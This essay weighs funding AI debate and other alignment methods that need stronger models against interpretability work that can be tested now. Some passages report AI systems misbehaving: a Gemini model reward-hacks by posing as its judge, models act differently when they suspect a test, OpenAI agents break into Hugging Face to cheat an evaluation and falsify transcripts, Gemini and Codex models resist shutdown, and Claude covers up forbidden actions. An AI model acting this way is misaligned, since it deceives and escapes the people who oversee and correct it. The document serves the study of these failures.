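# Funding alignment methods that only work once models are more capable

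## What it means for an alignment method to need stronger models

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Researchers can test most alignment methods on present systems. A smaller group is harder to assess because these methods use AI models as components. For example, one model might criticise another's answer, or two models might argue in front of a third. If the models are poor critics, the method achieves little, but its supporters expect that to change as models improve. A method is *capability-dependent* if it is expected to work only with models stronger than those available now. Its *missing condition* is the specific thing it lacks today.

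The best-known example is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Julian Michael and collaborators later tested it with people in place of models. They hired half of New York University's debating team, and the judges did well. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael took this as a reason to use debate on hard tasks "once the models are strong enough for this to matter". People disagree about how funders should treat a method that depends on stronger models.

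### Supervisors who cannot check the work

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes the model produce more of what they rated highly. Highly rated outputs match what the raters want only while the raters can tell good work from bad.

Irving and colleagues sorted tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture, for the model to copy. Other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, are beyond the person but easy to judge. In the hardest group, answers can have flaws too subtle for the person to notice even in the finished work. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike expected this last group to grow, because AI progress lets models attempt harder tasks but doesn't improve people's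 ability to evaluate them. His example was a model that writes an entire codebase; reviewers already miss many bugs in code that people wrote.

Many developers now have another AI model do the rating, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). It is cheaper, and for long tasks it may be the only practical option, but the judge is still fallible and may well be weaker than the model being trained. The result is often *reward hacking*, in which the model learns to score well by exploiting the judge's grading errors. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this at Google DeepMind, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics without using the answer key, and had a weaker Gemini model decide whether each solution was right. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and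 then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the model's solutions contained commentary in which it posed as the judge.

*Scalable oversight* methods help a weaker supervisor, human or AI, judge the work of a stronger model. Most of them rely on Leike's observation about the codebase, that checking a bug somebody has pointed out is much easier than finding it.

### One debate, step by step

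Irving and colleagues explain the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Two models, Alice and Bob, see the question and each states an answer. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. They then take turns making short statements to a judge. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. This goes on until one of them has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge then names a winner, and the reward is zero-sum, so whatever Bob gains Alice loses. Training pushes both models towards play that wins.

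The judge in this example only has to follow one line of objection and reply to its end, not survey every argument for and against every destination, because a debater with a better objection would have used it. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater who gives a false answer will lose, and models that play to win will learn to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues proved an idealised version of this with tools from complexity theory, but they thought only experiments could settle whether it holds for real judges and real models.

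The DeepMind experiments use a lopsided version. Alice solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, the *critic*, attacks her solution. The judge reads both and votes eight times. If six votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. A single model is trained in both roles, while the judge stays fixed. After training, the developers keep only Alice's first answer, since the argument was there to make the reward accurate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in the team's blog post of the same title, accept that Bob may lie, as long as Alice's answers are correct and aligned.

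Researchers usually test whether the opponent contributes anything by comparing debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer with no opponent. Under consultancy, Bob would praise the beaches of Bali, and the passport might never come up. In the original version, the experimenters assign the model a wrong answer half the time, and the judge can ask it questions. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, describe consultancy as a worst-case form of RLHF. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in roughly the same position as the judge in consultancy. But the comparison can make debate look better than it is, because a model that has to defend an answer it does not believe makes a poor consultant. Elasky, Nakasako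 and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, therefore make the comparison fairer by letting the consultant argue for its own answer.

Two methods related to debate also depend on capable models. The first, *amplification*, starts with a person who cannot answer a question but can break it into easier ones. The model answers the easier questions, the person combines the results, and developers train the model to give the combined answer directly. The trained model can then help with harder questions. Amplification fails if the model's partial answers are unreliable or if the person cannot find a useful way to divide the question.

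*AI-written critique* is a simpler method, in which a model lists possible flaws in an answer and the supervisor checks them. Leike reported that people found more flaws in summaries with this help, though he called the effect subtle at the time. Elasky and colleagues review earlier research which found that larger models are better critics but also write answers whose flaws are harder to find.

### Four missing conditions

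When debate shows no benefit in an experiment, the debaters may be too weak, or the judge may be unable to use their arguments. The judge may also have been able to check the task alone, leaving nothing to gain from debate, or training may never have reached the honest strategy. Experiments tend to involve more than one of these causes.

#### The debaters are too weak

Elasky and colleagues tried five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming problems and logic puzzles, and debate beat consultancy in three of them. In one of the failures, the debater was gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and the judge was the smaller gpt-oss-20B. The debater could solve about 68% of the programming problems, against 59% for the judge. But it was slightly worse than the judge alone at telling whether a given solution was correct, so it had no better information to pass on. The debater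 would have to get better at spotting errors that the judge misses, and a higher score on general benchmarks does not guarantee that skill.

Some weaknesses of this sort can be addressed without a new model. The research group Arcadia Alignment turned off its debaters' hidden reasoning to save money. Its critics then tended to report several nonexistent flaws before they reached a real one, and by then the judge had good reason to distrust them. Letting the critics reason before they respond would be expensive at that scale, but it is possible now.

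#### The judge cannot use the arguments

The gpt-oss pair had this problem as well. The judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in only 16–31% after reading a critic's argument. It mostly repeated what it had read instead of testing it, so even an excellent critic might not have helped. A later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), describes a capability threshold that the judge must reach before debate helps.

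Stronger debaters do not fix this, and they can make it worse. In the DeepMind team's preliminary runs, critiques had no word limit, and the critic soon won almost every debate because the judge favoured long critiques. The team had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer. The remedies that look promising change the judge or the format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that the weakest judges did better when two models worked through their disagreement step by step than when they argued against each other, while stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

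A new generation of models will not improve a human judge. Irving and colleagues worried that people would simply stick to what they already believed, and suggested majority votes and training for judges. Early evidence is more encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that people became more accurate after reading debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while most of the weaker AI judges did not. Part of that gap may be because two of the AI judges were already right about 85% of the time before they read any debate, compared with 41% for the people, and so had much less room to improve.

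#### The judge does not need the help

In an experiment by Kenton and colleagues, giving Alice an extra turn to answer Bob's critique made no difference with their usual judge. The extra turn helped once they disabled the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems by itself. The task and the model they trained to debate were the same in both cases. Kenton and colleagues raise a similar doubt about a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the model had largely mastered both solving the problems and judging solutions before training began.

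For debate to help, the gap between the judge's ability and the task's difficulty has to widen. Harder questions would widen it, and so would models that outgrow their supervisors, which is the situation that worries alignment researchers. The gap may therefore widen without anyone working on it. If AI judges improve as fast as the models they oversee, the gap may not widen on many tasks, but those tasks wouldn't need debate.

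#### Training does not reach the honest strategy

Irving and colleagues described how this could happen. Both models become honest, and with no lies left to expose, they lose the ability to expose them. One of them then starts lying again and wins for a while. The paper's theorem does not rule this out, because it applies to players who already play optimally and does not cover how models learn to play that way.

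In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on a newer form of debate in which a "prover" splits a claim into parts and an "estimator" gives each part a probability of being true. The prover then picks the part it thinks the estimator has most misjudged, and the debate continues from there. In theory honest play wins, but in the experiment the prover hardly moved from its starting behaviour and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can find, and they say that small scale is not the main reason. That seems too confident, because debaters too weak to argue coherently would produce much the same results. Their models were small, with between one and eight billion parameters, and in the sample debate they print, the parts have little to do with the claim they should support.

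A side experiment by Kenton and colleagues is better evidence. When they rewarded a critic for labelling solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do this accurately. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. So the critic was capable enough, but the second reward didn't train it effectively. The team suspects the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent. The fix would be a cleaner reward, different rules or another training algorithm. A more capable model might help, or it might just find the dishonest shortcut sooner.

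### Reading a failed test

A disappointing debate experiment can justify opposite funding decisions, depending on why it failed. If the critic was no better than the judge, the failure is weak evidence about debate, and the obvious response is to repeat the test with a better critic. An experiment in which the judge needed no help is even weaker evidence, because it didn't test the method. But if the judge ignored a good critic or gave in to a bad one, the failure is real evidence about that kind of judge, and a funder who waits for stronger debaters may get a worse result. The most damaging failure would be if training still rewarded dishonesty on a hard task with a capable critic and a competent judge, because debate's central claim is that playing to win leads to the truth.

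Researchers can check some of this with a small audit. Elasky and colleagues suggest using a few problems with known answers to test whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. Anyone who claims that a method only needs stronger models should be able to say which condition is missing and what measurement would show that it has been met. Otherwise, they can blame any failure on weak models for as long as the funding lasts.

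### The choice for funders

Laboratories, governments and philanthropies all pay for this work. Google DeepMind trains debaters in-house. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes the work on debate by the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving supported the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. Irving has also announced a Coefficient Giving grant to Resolution, a new alignment organisation that he helps to lead and whose strategy depends heavily on theory. Each funder has to decide how much to spend now on a method when models capable enough to make it work might arrive next year, much later or never.

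Some would fund such methods early, because they take time to develop and must be ready when the models are. Others would fund only what researchers can test on today's models, where they can tell whether they are making progress. A third group would wait and leave most of the work to stronger AI systems, which could do the research faster than people. Some conclude that stronger models will not help, because the capabilities that help an honest debater also help a dishonest one.

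## The case for funding these methods early

Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, makes the fullest case for funding capability-dependent methods before models can use them. He was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and now holds that post at Resolution. He accepts that debate works poorly at present, and told 80,000 Hours in an interview that models can argue for only a couple of turns before their accuracy declines and the debate breaks down. People can debate for hours and trade hundreds of points, and Irving expects superintelligent models to manage that too. He therefore thinks today's experiments test the wrong kind of debater.

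### Why today's evidence may not carry over

Irving's main worry is what he calls a "phase shift" as models pass human level. Until then, people can check most of a model's work, and training corrects the mistakes they catch. After that, they can no longer check most of it, and all the data developers have comes from the earlier period. Irving argued about this in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, his co-author on the debate paper and now Anthropic's chief executive. Irving says Amodei thought a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew.

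One of Irving's examples is Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022. The team trained it to answer factual questions without saying anything racist, and then trained it on poetry. Its factual answers stayed free of racism, but it readily produced racist poems. Another example comes from the board game Go, where a program that trains against one opponent of fixed strength learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses and then loses badly to a good player. A model trained by a human supervisor could learn to exploit the supervisor's weaknesses in the same way.

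Both examples show trained behaviour breaking down in new conditions, but neither shows that the breakdown happens at human level. The interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that Sparrow was a weak model and that a much stronger one would surely apply the same rule to poems. Irving partly agreed. He said that better models may well generalise better, but that developers rely on this too much.

Irving's case doesn't depend on the phase shift being certain, because mistakes in alignment can do much more harm than mistakes in capability. In his example, each new superintelligent model has a 20% chance of turning out weak and a 20% chance of taking over the world. A developer will notice a weak model and try again, but can't try again after a takeover. So even a moderate chance that current evidence is misleading is a reason to look for other evidence. Irving suggests training models as close to the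 future ones as possible, designing small experiments around an obstacle that should appear later, or writing down a mathematical model of the future. Debate has had a mathematical theory from the start.

### Checking a sum of 1,024 numbers

The theory depends on a judge being able to settle a very large dispute by narrowing it to a very small one. Suppose a list contains 1,024 numbers and the judge has time to read only one. Alice claims the numbers add up to 512,400. Bob says she is wrong, and the true total is 512,300.

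The judge asks Alice to commit to a total for each half of the list. She says that the first 512 numbers add up to 256,000 and the last 512 to 256,400. The judge confirms that these two figures add up to her original total, so if that total was false, at least one of the halves must be false too. Bob says the second half is wrong. The judge now ignores the first half and asks Alice to commit to totals for two blocks of 256 within the second. Each halving leaves her defending a false total for a shorter block. After ten halvings the block is a single number. Alice says it is 587, the judge looks at the list and finds 487, and Bob wins.

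The judge has done ten additions and read one number. A list of about a million numbers would need 20 halvings, and a billion would need 30. If Alice is honest, she can't lose, because she can give the true total of any block Bob disputes. Irving and colleagues described the same procedure for counting the prime numbers below a large limit, where the judge finishes by testing whether a single number is prime.

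This only works if Bob knows which half is false at every step, so he must be able to add up the blocks himself. If he disputes a correct half, Alice can tell the truth from then on and win. To find a single false number, Bob has to pick the right half ten times in a row. If he guesses, he succeeds in an average of one in 1,024 debates. If he picks the right half 90% of the time, he succeeds in about 35% of debates, and at 99% he succeeds in about 90%.

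The arithmetic gives one reason why a method might show little benefit for years and then improve quickly, although real arguments are messier than sums and judges make mistakes.

### What the 2018 theorem says

Irving and colleagues proved a much more general result. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Computer scientists use this as a rough standard for practical computation. Working alone, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. If a model proposes a solution and the judge only has to check it, as with a completed sudoku, the judge can answer the questions in the class NP.

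Debate goes further. In a debate of two statements, Alice says *x*, Bob replies *y*, and the judge *H* either accepts Alice's answer to the question *q*, written *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1, or rejects it. With perfect play, Alice wins exactly when

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, when there is something she can say to which Bob has no successful reply. Every extra turn adds another "there is a statement" or "for every reply". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal debate gives the right answer. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. A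 novice can't work that out, but can count the score after two perfect players have finished a game.

The judge doesn't have to read much, either. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater writes out a whole computation and the other points to a faulty step. By the paper's formula, the judge could settle a dispute over a circuit of a billion logic gates by reading about 33 bits.

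The theoretical results for debate assume optimal play. For the hardest problems in PSPACE, optimal play may take an exponential number of steps, and no realistic model will have that much computing power. Irving and colleagues said that these results were only analogies and that they didn't expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. If debate needed optimal players, models would never become capable enough for it to work, and funding it early would achieve nothing.

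### Debaters with limited computing power

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, set a more realistic standard. An honest debater should be able to beat a liar with unlimited computing power while doing only a polynomial amount of work, not much more than solving the problem takes. The judge should need only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the computation is. They proved that debate rules meeting this standard exist for any polynomial-time computation whose steps a person could check.

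In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and a person checks only that step. If a model has drafted a long contract, the person reads a few sentences instead of the whole document.

Another version allows for disagreement between people. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves out one study because of a flaw in its methods. She also has to predict what share of people would agree about the flaw, say three quarters. If Bob challenges her, the judge asks a number of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close to her prediction. The judge has to ask more people when small errors in individual steps could change the final conclusion, so this version suits problems where the answer doesn't depend on any one judgement.

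These debaters still have to be very capable. Alice must solve the problem and explain her reasoning in steps that a careful person could check, given enough time. Bob must find the bad step in what could be a very long document. Both must predict human judgements accurately, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede may be too much to assume. Still, unlike unlimited computing power, these are abilities a model could acquire. The 2023 result therefore made debate depend on an unmet condition that progress in AI could plausibly meet.

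The tradeoff was that it covers fewer problems, because it leaves out work that nobody could check step by step even with plenty of time. On such work, a dishonest debater could win with an obfuscated argument, which is a long, false argument whose flaw neither side can find.

### How long the theory has taken

Theorists have since partly reversed this setback. The 2025 prover-estimator protocol, which Guan and Hou later tested, covers more problems but gives weaker guarantees. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) strengthened those guarantees. In its example, Alice supports a claim by reporting that most published papers on the subject agree with it. If she says two thirds agree when fewer than half do, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob then has at least a one in four chance of catching her by checking, at random, one of the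 papers she counted as agreeing.

But if Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 agree, a single false report could reverse the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, Bob wins if he shows that her argument is this fragile. Honesty is then each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

This result came eight years after the first theorem, and somebody still has to turn the proofs into a working training method. That is fairly good evidence for a long *lead time*, the time between deciding to develop a method and having it ready to use. Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years, though he allows that it could take ten. Resolution points out that if groups in separate organisations share ideas every six months, they will exchange ideas very few times before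 then. If a funder waits until models are good debaters, the rules of the debate may not be ready.

Progress may take less time than this history suggests, because few people worked on the problem and more money might have sped it up. Irving thinks some of the missing ideas could take only six months to a year if the mathematics turns out to be shallow. But on his timeline, even a year is a large part of the time left.

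*Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2025) also argues against delay. Kim and colleagues think that people can correct a model while it is only moderately more capable than they are. Once superintelligence exists, the gap in capability may be too wide, and the model might control the systems people would need to intervene. This argument supports early alignment research in general more than it supports debate. Kim and colleagues doubt that debate alone could be enough, because a person still has to judge the arguments.

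Early work would also matter if governments slowed AI development, as Irving wants them to. He thinks that even a pause of a few months could let developers use safer training methods that run two to ten times slower than the usual ones. Developers could use these methods only if someone had already worked them out.

### Finding problems while they are cheap

Early research can be worth the money even if it doesn't produce a working method. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran debates in which people argued about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Each time she found a way for the dishonest side to win, she changed the rules to block it, until she found one she couldn't block, the obfuscated argument. She and Paul Christiano described it in 2020, when language models were far too weak to take part in such debates. Much of the later theory is an attempt to solve this problem.

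The best concrete example supporting Irving's position is a cheap study with human debaters, which exposed a problem that he thinks could affect any method in which models help to supervise stronger models. He wants researchers to celebrate such findings, as complexity theorists do when they prove that a whole family of techniques can't settle a famous question. Researchers can use these obstacles to rule out bad algorithms or to persuade governments that they need to slow down.

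Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better than theirs on the same problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, which the debaters can consult but not look inside. Researchers who want further progress now know that they need to drop the black-box assumption.

The case also depends on developers acting on what researchers find, which is a weaker part of it. Resolution acknowledges that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how developers train the largest models. Irving hopes to do better by showing developers pairs of algorithms, with a proof or small experiment showing that one fails and the other works, and asking them to repeat the test on their own systems.

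### Why laboratories may leave a gap

AI companies have the best models and far more money than any charity, but Irving thinks their experience steers them away from these methods. Their researchers have learned from decades of machine learning that running experiments works, and he says they do hardly any theory. Resolution adds that the companies' safety research has "collapsed into too few total bets" and that urgent problems with current models draw people away from more distant ones. If those few bets share an assumption that stops holding once models pass human level, they could all fail together.

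Resolution was recruiting and raising money when it published this, so it had an interest in describing a gap it could fill. Google DeepMind also complicates the argument, because it trains debaters and employs Jonah Brown-Cohen, an author of the 2023 paper and both 2026 theory papers.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces a $7.5 million grant for outside researchers. OpenAI says it is funding them partly because of the need for work that would matter "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale". It also says that laboratories have no particular advantage in many useful kinds of research.

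### The money so far

OpenAI's grant went to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with backing from governments, companies and charities. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The fund has grown to £27 million, and individual projects usually receive between £50,000 and £1 million.

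Only part of this money supports capability-dependent methods. One grant went to LawZero, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Another grant pays researchers at Stanford to make the results of training easier to predict, which could be useful with models of any strength.

In July 2026 Resolution announced a commitment of up to $160 million from Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", as Pirate Wires (2026) reported. Resolution will receive $108 million, and another $52 million if its hiring and need for computing power justify it. The $108 million alone is about three times the size of the Alignment Project.

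Resolution was about a month old at the time. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the UK institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, an alignment theory startup, had launched it in June under its original name, Sequent. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant only six weeks after the first conversation about it. Debate is again only part of the plan, which also includes theories of how models learn, research on their personalities, and philosophy.

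Resolution gives two main reasons for spending this much now. First, the strongest models can now make real progress on theoretical problems, and a proof is easier to check than most experimental results, so AI could speed up theoretical research sooner than other kinds. Second, philanthropists have more money for AI safety than they used to, and Resolution expects much more from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's stock market listing. It wants to show that a nonprofit can turn such sums into research while developers are still some way from superintelligence.

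The organisation describes debate and its other projects as bets "all of which could fail", and it knows of no approach that is highly likely to succeed by itself. It also accepts that debate would be useless if training never reached the honest strategy. Irving hopes that success in one or two areas, perhaps including the discovery of a serious obstacle, would justify the whole organisation. That may be a reasonable way to spend money on a problem this uncertain, but it makes the spending hard to judge while the work is under way. The extra $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, so Coefficient Giving could pay the full amount before any of the bets has produced a result.

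## The case for funding work that can be tested on today's models

Coefficient Giving may wait years to learn whether its grant to Resolution paid for anything useful. Some alignment researchers think a delay like that damages the research, because people without results to measure can spend years improving a method in ways that don't matter, and neither they nor their funder will notice. These alignment researchers would rather the money go to work on existing models, where an experiment can show within weeks whether an idea works.

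Two well-documented decisions of this kind come from *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model. Its most ambitious goal, a complete account of how a network works, was also a long-term bet, although interpretability does not depend on stronger models the way debate does. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had dropped this goal as its main aim, and Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later.

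### Better scores, little progress

As a language model reads text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. A single number rarely stands for one idea, so researchers use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. They hope each entry stands for something a person could name, such as a city or a legal document. If this worked completely, they could look up what a model was representing at any moment.

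A Google DeepMind team worked on sparse autoencoders for much of 2024, judging them by how accurately they reproduced the original activations and how few entries they needed. The scores improved, but the team says in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025) that six months of this work taught it little about whether the technique could serve its purpose. Nobody expected a perfect reproduction or knew what a slightly better one would make possible.

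The usual way of reporting the scores also made the technique look better than it was. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that when a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) version of the activations replaces the real ones in a single layer, the model predicts text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Few readers noticed, because most papers reported the damage as an increase in *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, but both appear as an increase of 0.5. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality".

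The team learned more once it applied the technique to specific tasks. It had predicted that detectors based on sparse autoencoders would work better on unfamiliar data than simpler detectors, but this was mostly false. Attempts to make models forget particular knowledge also went badly. The technique did well when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. It showed, for example, that models have internal signals for whether they can recall facts about a person or place. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, and it doubts it could have made that decision confidently from the original scores.

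Debate researchers could make the same mistake. They could spend years raising debaters' win rates or strengthening theorems about ideal players without learning whether debate helps a real judge supervise a real model better.

### Proxy tasks

The DeepMind team's remedy is the *proxy task*, an objective task that researchers can attempt on current models to track progress towards a goal they can't yet test. The team checks a proxy task by asking whether success on it would change researchers' minds about the distant goal. If it wouldn't, researchers need a different task.

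One such goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they suspect a test. Researchers can't try this on models that don't exist yet, but Anthropic found a version of the problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Henry's summary in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), the model never took the misaligned action in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, and it said it suspected a test in more than 80 of them.

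Anthropic's researchers wanted to know how the model would behave if it didn't suspect that the scenarios were fictional. They compared its activations on sentences such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The differences gave them directions that seemed to represent the suspicion, and they pushed the model's activations away from these directions while it worked through the scenarios, a technique called *steering*. The model voiced less suspicion. It took the misaligned action in 0 to 5% of cases under most settings, and in up to 8 or 9% with some directions. Steering with random directions had neither effect.

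Google DeepMind describes this as interpretability researchers fixing a broken alignment test, which slightly overstates the result. The 8% comes from the settings with the largest effect. The direction may also have represented misbehaviour as well as suspicion, a possibility the team raises but thinks unlikely. Anthropic thought that noticing a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, whereas the DeepMind team wrote that the model was choosing ethical actions in order to pass. Still, the original test had given a rate of zero, and the researchers learned during a single pre-release audit that they couldn't rely on that figure.

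The DeepMind team also learned from the experiment which tool to use. The team says it would have predicted that sparse autoencoders would help with an abstract concept like this one, but the autoencoders did no better than steering with a direction taken from one pair of prompts.

A proxy task can test understanding too. Anthropic had one group train a model with a hidden objective, then asked four other teams to investigate the model without telling them what was wrong. The DeepMind team admires this exercise but points out that the investigators received a sample of the training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, so part of the challenge was just to search the data cleverly.

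### Misbehaviour that already exists

Researchers had theorised for years about models that recognise when they are being tested, but the DeepMind team says it saw almost no such behaviour before 2025. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gives its recent appearance as a main reason for the team's change of direction. More capable models have more interesting faults, so researchers can now study many problems they once had to imagine.

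Some of these faults are serious. In July 2026, according to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn how to cheat on an evaluation without being caught. Investigators from the safety groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, where, as Henry recounts, they had to rely mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not rule out having missed better forgeries. OpenAI said that the monitoring system it uses for deployed models would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but the system wasn't running.

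A funder could find plenty of necessary work to fund here without any theory of superintelligence, such as getting existing monitors switched on and developing monitors that don't depend on what the agents write. For example, Goodfire has built *probes*, simple detectors that read a model's activations, for an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking.

Testing real models can also reveal that researchers imagined the wrong problem. The DeepMind team studied Gemini 2.5 Pro in a test where it solved mathematics problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would cause the computer to shut it down. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, though its behavior looked like the drive for self-preservation that theorists had long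 predicted. When the instructions said that shutdown came first, it always complied. Another group, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even then, so the explanation may not cover every model. But Gemini didn't have a survival drive, so a method for removing one wouldn't have fixed its behavior.

Interpretability has had trouble with changing models as well. Many of its techniques suit models that make one prediction at a time, but developers have since built models that write long chains of reasoning, use tools and act over many steps. Google DeepMind says most existing techniques struggle with these newer models. One difficulty is that a reasoning model picks its words partly at random, which breaks techniques that trace an answer smoothly back to its causes. People who design oversight methods for superhuman models today have to guess much further ahead.

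### What the DeepMind team kept

The new approach keeps much of the old one. The team still treats complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several, and says this could still work with more time and money. It continues to use sparse autoencoders for discovery. It also wants part of the field to do curiosity-driven research, although its members disagree about how large that part should be. But the team now judges all of this work by whether it helps with a task.

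The team's curiosity-driven projects start with a fixed period of free exploration, ideally two weeks. The researchers then look for a task that would confirm what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they try another approach or project. They also try simple methods before complicated ones. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it gives extra weight to the chance that human-level AI arrives in two to five years.

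One reader of the post objected that this way of thinking drives people away from great discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, let alone promised results within ten years. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights, but thinks the field already does too much of it because researchers enjoy it. That is an impression, and the team admits it finds the balance hard to judge. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability.

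The DeepMind team may also have lowered its ambitions too early. Henry reports that Goodfire claims in a recent essay that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Goodfire calls the audits behind this claim preliminary, and its example from the largest model is a hand-picked selection. If fuller audits support the claim, the team will have stepped back from its old goal shortly before it became achievable.

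### Anthropic's decision a year later

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on breaking a network down into parts that people could understand and describing how those parts produce its behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey explains that a complete account of this kind has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

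Most of Lindsey's reasons concern current models. Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic needs to explain why, and the explanation often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Its researchers also want to catch such behaviour during training and use, and to predict how a change in training will affect a model.

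Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to monitor models. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly.

Lindsey is more hopeful about newer tools that turn activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one made of two language models. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the second reads only the description and tries to recreate the activation. Training rewards the pair when the recreated activation is close to the original, so the description has to contain the information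 needed to recreate it.

That training doesn't reward descriptions for being clear or true, but the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. When they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool exposed cases where the model believed it was in a test and didn't say so, and they confirmed these findings by other methods. AI agents given the tool also did better than agents without it at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. They could succeed even when they had no access to the training data, which removes the shortcut the DeepMind team had noticed in the earlier exercise.

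The tool is trained on a score for how well it reproduces activations, and the DeepMind team learned little from that kind of score in 2024. The result is persuasive because of the audits. Lindsey says that Anthropic now runs monitors based on this type of tool on its products, but that they are not reliable enough to be the main defence.

These tools also use AI models as components, as debate does. Both halves of the method start as copies of the model under study. In 2018, the method would probably have needed more capable language models than existed. A funder who waited until somebody could test it would have lost little, because the models worth studying were the ones capable enough to run it.

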